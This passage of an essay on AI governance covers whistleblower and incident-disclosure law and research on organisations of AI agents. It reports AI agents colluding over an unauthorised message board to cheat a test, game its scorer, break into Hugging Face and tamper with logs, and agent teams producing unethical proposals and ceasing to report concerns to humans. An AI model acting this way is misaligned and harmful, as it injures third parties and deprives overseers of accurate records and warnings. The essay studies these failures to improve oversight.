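SB 53 protects staff who report a catastrophic danger as well as those who report a breach of the law, and it overrides contracts that would stop them. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and regularly update directors on those reports. But this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger by chance would have to rely on more general laws.

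The law protects only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators. Two former OpenAI employees blamed their dismissal on their contact with evaluators. Even if they were right, SB 53 might not have protected those conversations.

Neither law pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties, and the penalties are small. Anthropic took in a million dollars about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. If corporate fraud is any guide, protection without a reward will persuade only a few employees to speak. Larger fines would help. So would a fixed payment from public funds for a warning that proves correct, since the payment would not depend on anyone having suffered a loss.

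A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect workers nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover independent contractors as well as employees, prevent companies from using contracts to remove these rights, and let workers who suffer retaliation seek reinstatement and double back pay. Like the state laws, it would not offer whistleblowers a reward.

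### How long companies took to disclose incidents

The incidents of 2026 show that disclosure can be delayed because an organisation has not noticed a problem, as well as because it is hiding one. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI, by its own account, did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It published a detailed report on 26 August.

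On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The public learned of the earliest test more than three months after it happened, though these dates do not show how much of that time passed before Anthropic noticed. Companies can disclose incidents faster, as OpenAI did when it published an account within about five days of an agent evading its internet restrictions on 20 September.

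Both state deadlines start only when a company discovers an incident or determines that it has happened. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August under California's 15-day rule, or until 23 July under New York's 72-hour rule. A company that monitors its agents badly will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer deadlines to meet. A law could reduce this advantage by requiring companies to keep and regularly check records of what their agents do.

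The legal definition of an incident is also narrow. Under SB 53, a stolen or uncontrolled model generally counts only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, if this shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A break-in that exposes private data but injures nobody might not count.

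Some delay before telling the public is justified, because other attackers can use a description of a security flaw that the company hasn't yet repaired. That justifies telling the authorities and the victims first, but not keeping the public waiting once the repair is finished. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and from 2027 the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary. The Federal Reserve releases its transcripts after five years. Releasing each incident report after a fixed but much shorter delay would let outsiders compare companies and see which ones keep making the same mistake.

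California must also let members of the public report critical safety incidents. A victim that suspects an AI agent is responsible can therefore alert the state even if the developer has not yet noticed that its agent has left the test.

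## Organisations whose members are AI systems

Audits, term limits and whistleblower laws mostly assume that an organisation's members are people. Companies now also build organisations out of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In an AI organisation, agents have different roles, communicate with one another and work towards a common goal. Some are very large. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once in the group that produced its proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

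The agents are often copies of one model. They have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and differ only in their instructions and in what they have read and done since starting work.

### A consultancy and a software team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a team of agents behaves as well as a single agent. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its model Claude Opus 4.1. They set 12 tasks in which the best business result conflicted with the principles that Anthropic publishes and trains Claude to follow.

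Ten of the tasks went to an AI consultancy. The researchers based each on an enforcement action by an American federal agency. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25%, and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and minorities who refinance repeatedly and pay late fees. (The lender Countrywide paid $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory lending.) Agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received the same request and a list of the roles, and had to simulate the consultants' discussion before writing a proposal.

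AI graders scored the proposals from 1 to 7, once for business value and once for adherence to Anthropic's principles. The organisations scored higher than single agents on business value but 2.92 points lower on adherence. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals scored close to 7. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. In a task about marketing painkillers, single agents averaged 5.16 on adherence and organisations averaged 3.42.

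The researchers also asked members of the public to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. The raters judged what would happen if the client carried out the proposal, regardless of how carefully it was worded. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38. Only one person rated each proposal, and no rater was chosen for expertise in ethics. Still, their ratings make it unlikely that the gap was just a quirk of the AI graders.

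An AI software team did the other two tasks, which needed no graders because the researchers could run the finished programs. One program had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract the most views, using data in which false articles tended to be more popular. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge. The teams' programs attracted more views and cut costs further than the single agents' programs, but they also recommended more false articles and missed more cases of sepsis.

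### How the principles got lost

Dividing the work meant that some agents never received a constraint that applied to the whole task. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote documentation saying that the system would minimise the spread of misinformation. Another agent wrote the ranking code, which ranked articles higher if they seemed likely to be false. Neither agent could see the other's work. False articles made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent. In another run, an agent whose instructions did not mention misinformation devised a strategy that maximised it.

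In the consultancy, some agents did consider the whole problem and object. Their colleagues often ignored them, without any manager having to overrule them. If an agent refused to contribute, the others stopped emailing it and kept sharing work with each other, so the agent writing the proposal heard mainly from those who had taken part.

Agents also tended to help one another, adding caveats to a colleague's unethical suggestion rather than rejecting it. In the bank task, a single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested fairer loans and financial education. An organisation of agents recommended concentrating on areas with household incomes below $45,000. Some of its agents had raised ethical concerns, and the organisation responded by adding a "Compliance Documentation Framework" to the proposal to help the bank defend itself to regulators.

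Reviewers did little to prevent this. Each coder in the software team needed a colleague's approval, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the code without checking whether it conflicted with their own work. The agent that approved the strategy for maximising misinformation had itself written a more balanced method. The paper lists experiments showing that simple forms of review do not close the gap among its contributions, but reports none in its main text or appendices. The evidence shows that some reviewers were careless, but not what a reviewer with the full brief and a veto could do.

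Shen and colleagues tested whether an organisation's structure matters. They created 90 consultancies with between 3 and 16 agents, some hierarchical, some flat and some with random connections. The structure made little difference, but organisations scored lower on ethics when more of their agents had instructions to ignore it. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to keep an AI organisation to its principles by changing its reporting lines. However, the experiment varied which agents could talk to each other, and did not give any agent the power to stop the work.

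### How far the result extends

The gap almost disappeared in two of the three types of task when the researchers repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released three months after Opus 4.1. The table shows the organisations' average score minus the single agents', with scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
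|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | About the same | −0.142 | About the same |

The researchers suspect that Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 extra safety training for this kind of work. In the news task, both the single agents and the teams behaved better than before, but the gap between them remained. Even in the consultancy, a few of Opus 4.5's proposals scored very low on ethics.

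The organisations' business advantage shrank along with the ethics gap, so they may have seemed more effective largely because they were willing to do what the client asked. The scoring encouraged this result, because the business graders were told to mark down a proposal that turned to a "more generic or ethical problem".

OpenAI's models showed no similar gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team. GPT-5-mini did worse business work in teams, partly because its agents often failed to send emails in the right format. These models all date from 2025, so the size of the gap in current systems is unknown. The experiment still shows that testing one agent is not enough to establish how a team of its copies will behave.

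### Staff who can refuse

Leaders usually need other people to carry out their decisions, which gives everyone else some protection. *Liberty by Design*, an online book about government in an age of AI, argues that automation would remove this protection. Employees may refuse an unethical task, and those who comply may still tell the public about it. If enough of them leave, the organisation stops working. Most soldiers would not fire on civilians, which makes a coup harder to stage, but a commander with a fully automated army might not face that obstacle.

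The argument applies even in the book's hypothetical case where developers have made AI safe and aligned with its users. Such agents might carry out a leader's harmful orders precisely because they work as intended.

The number of employees who know about a fraud also affects the chance that someone reports it. Suppose fifty employees know, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 92%. If the employees are instead fifty copies of one model that all respond in the same way, the chance is still only 5%. In practice, human employees influence one another and copies vary somewhat, so the difference is probably smaller.

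But human staff are not a very reliable safeguard. Shen and colleagues based their consultancy tasks on the conduct of organisations run by people. Wells Fargo, an American bank, opened millions of accounts without its customers' permission, and Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. Both must have needed many employees to cooperate. Staff can also use their power against the people guarding a mission, as OpenAI's staff did when its board dismissed Sam Altman.

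Developers could instead train agents to refuse. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) describes earlier work on "rebel agents", which may reject a goal or plan that conflicts with their own motivation. Agents are also easier to inspect than people in one respect, because a company can record every message they send and every action they take, whereas it has no record of its employees' private conversations.

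Somebody has to decide what the agents will refuse to do. Employers do not create their employees' consciences, but an agent's conscience comes mostly from its developer. If a bank uses another company's model, the developer's training may stop the bank from misusing it. An AI company that automates its own work has less of this protection, because its agents might need to refuse the same leaders who control their training.

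Refusals may also be weaker in teams. In some versions of their tasks, Shen and colleagues instructed agents to ignore ethics. In the sepsis task, single agents consistently refused to discharge patients whose lives were in danger, while organisations were more willing to put costs first.

### Agents that refused but stopped reporting

Zarov and colleagues at the company General Reasoning trained a single model to act as a whole organisation. A chief-executive agent could hire up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. The agents communicated through a message board, and all received the same reward, based on the organisation's results.

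Working as an organisation raised the model's score on a set of difficult mathematical proofs from 23.8% to 39.0%, though it did not help with coding. Across several kinds of task, a single agent that produced the same amount of text achieved about four-fifths of the average gain but took about three times as long. AI organisations may therefore avoid some of the slowness that makes human companies easier to control.

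The researchers also put the organisation through three safety scenarios at ten points during training, with thirty runs each time.

| Scenario | Did agents refuse? | Reporting early in training | Reporting later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can take control away from a human committee | No agent took control | Every run included a report to an inspector | At most 7% of runs |
| Engineers must sign a falsified safety report | At least 99% refused | 68% of engineers told the regulator | 36–38% at the lowest point, 53% at the end |
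| Colleagues press agents to join a cyberattack | No agent joined | Agents told the evaluators in 77% of runs | None by the end |

The agents still refused, and most still recognised that something was wrong, but in two of the scenarios they almost stopped telling humans about it. Zarov and colleagues call this "insularity". They suggest it developed because training rewarded the organisation's results but never rewarded reporting to outsiders.

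Their experiment does not test that explanation, because they did not train an agent alone on the same tasks for comparison. The decline may have had little to do with teamwork. The model is also much less capable than the leading ones. But the results are a reason to test refusal and reporting separately. An agent that quietly declines to take part gives outsiders little protection if the other agents can carry on without it, as they did in Shen and colleagues' consultancy.

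### The attack on Hugging Face

The cyberattack scenario imitates the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a computer-security test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises what he and two METR employees found. About 1,200 agents working in separate environments found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, they had developed a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days working together on ways to make the scoring system accept their cheating.

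According to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language account, METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board and about 700 agents that later took part in the attack. OpenAI had not set these agents up as an organisation, but they divided up the work and pursued a shared goal. A company may therefore need to watch for organisations that it never meant to create.

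About 500 of the agents took no part in the attack, though some of them may never have come across the plan. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one agent that judged another's activity to be malicious and decided not to participate. But according to Zarov and colleagues, none of the agents alerted a human.

The incident also weakens the claim that AI organisations are easy to inspect. The investigators could read the agents' messages, which would rarely be possible after a human conspiracy, but Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs. A company therefore has to keep its records where its agents cannot change them, and someone has to read them in time to act. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents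 systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

### Protections among copies of one model

Term limits work on people partly because the successor is a different person. If a company replaces an agent with a new copy of the same model, the successor has the same tendencies but none of its predecessor's memories. Replacing the agent could still break up a harmful arrangement between particular agents, much as random matching reduced bribery in Abbink's experiment, but it would not fix a fault that all the copies share.

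The limit would also have to cover shared records, because a new agent that reads the old message board could continue its predecessor's plan. But deleting the board would also remove useful knowledge, including the reasons for safety rules. A company could instead keep the records and regularly switch to a different developer's model, which would be closer to appointing a new person. The new model might need time to learn the work, as new auditors do, and it might share some of the old model's faults if both learned from similar data.

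An independent reviewer has to differ from the agents it reviews. A second copy of the same agent can catch an occasional slip, but it will tend to miss whatever the first copy consistently misses. The reviewer also needs to see the organisation's full brief, because a reviewer that sees only the sub-task may not know which constraint is missing. More review does not necessarily mean better oversight. In Zarov and colleagues' experiment, the share of runs in which agents reviewed one another's work rose from 40% to 67% during training. The agents were learning to improve results that earned a reward, and over the same period they reported fewer concerns to humans.

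An AI whistleblower would need a way to reach someone outside its team, and training that makes it willing to do so. It would not need protection from dismissal or compensation for a lost career. Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding agents for reporting. A company could quietly undo such training more easily than it could silence employees one at a time, so an outside evaluator would have to check regularly that agents still report planted problems.

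Agents that report too readily would also cause problems. If each of 10,000 agents raises one false alarm every thousand days, the person receiving the reports gets about ten false alarms a day and may start to ignore the reports. *Whistleblowing and the machine* adds that whistleblowing is not simply a desirable tool for holding organisations to account, because it breaks rules. An agent that can send documents to outsiders whenever it suspects wrongdoing may leak patients' records because it misunderstood an invoice. A private channel to an independent board committee or a regulator would reduce this risk.

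### Companies run by AI agents

It may be hard to tell which agent did something wrong. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person who asks an AI system to improve a slow internet connection. The system makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, the police arrive because somebody's agent has used a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the rest report that they stayed within their instructions.

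One proposal is a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Delaware law requires a company's directors to be human, so a fully AI-run company would need new law there. Every official act of an A-corp would carry a secure digital certificate, which would let a court trace the act to the company and its human owners. The agent in charge could give its subordinates limited permissions, such as the right to sign small contracts.

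Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to become coherent over time. Agents need money and computing power whatever their goals, so those in charge will try to share control only with agents with the same goals. A-corps that choose badly will waste their resources and fail. The survivors should then respond to fines and damages, because losing money would make their goals harder to achieve.

This could make AI organisations easier to hold responsible, but it would not give them good goals. An A-corp's managers would audit their subordinates to protect whatever goals the company already had, and Kuipers thought a corporation's internal checks work in much the same way. Competition would favour A-corps that accumulate resources, which could lead even one with a charitable mission to seek revenue.

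The threat of damages also deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. Suppose an A-corp has £1 million and is considering a plan that would earn £500,000 but has a 10% chance of causing £50 million of harm. The expected harm is £5 million. If the harm occurs, a court can take at most £1.5 million from the company, so the company's expected loss is £150,000 and the plan looks profitable to it. Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold the human owners responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Compulsory insurance would also help, since the insurer would have a reason to inspect the company.

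### Checks that fail together

All these protections assume that the overseers can understand what they are overseeing. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government make the same assumption without stating it. He considers a superintelligent AI with authority over some limited area of public life, and asks whether it could meet six requirements that people place on institutions such as central banks. For example, people must be able to hold the AI to account, correct it or shut it down, and keep it within its assigned area.

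Rost finds serious failures on four of the six. He thinks better institutional design could deal with two of these by keeping the AI within its area and making the arrangement resilient. He thinks the other two need new theory. Citizens cannot judge the reasons for a decision if they cannot understand those reasons. And if they can never effectively challenge the AI, they remain under its power even if it treats them well.

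He also argues that normally independent checks begin to fail together when the overseers are far less capable than those they oversee. A central bank's economists may know more than members of parliament do, but parliament, the courts and the press can each follow enough of the argument to catch different mistakes. If none of them could follow it, three checks would add little over one.

Suppose three overseers each miss 20% of serious faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.8% of these faults. But if half of each overseer's misses come from a shared inability to understand the system, all three miss about 10%, and adding a fourth overseer hardly helps.

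Rost's argument is theoretical and concerns a system that does not yet exist. The Hugging Face investigation showed that people can still understand much of what present AI organisations do, given enough time, but its three investigators relied on AI agents to analyse much of the material. *Liberty by Design* also recommends using AI for oversight, on a larger scale, by having legislatures and courts use it to oversee governments and companies that use AI. This could narrow the gap in ability, provided the overseers' AI does not share the faults of the AI it is checking, as it would if a regulator used the same model as the company it inspected.

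Some limits work even if nobody can follow the system's reasoning. A bank can cap how much an AI organisation spends in a day, and a data centre can cut off its computing power on a fixed date unless a human committee votes to renew it. These limits are crude, and agents that can break out of a test may also get around a spending cap. But a cap and an audit would probably fail for different reasons, so adding a cap to an audit should give more protection than adding a second audit.
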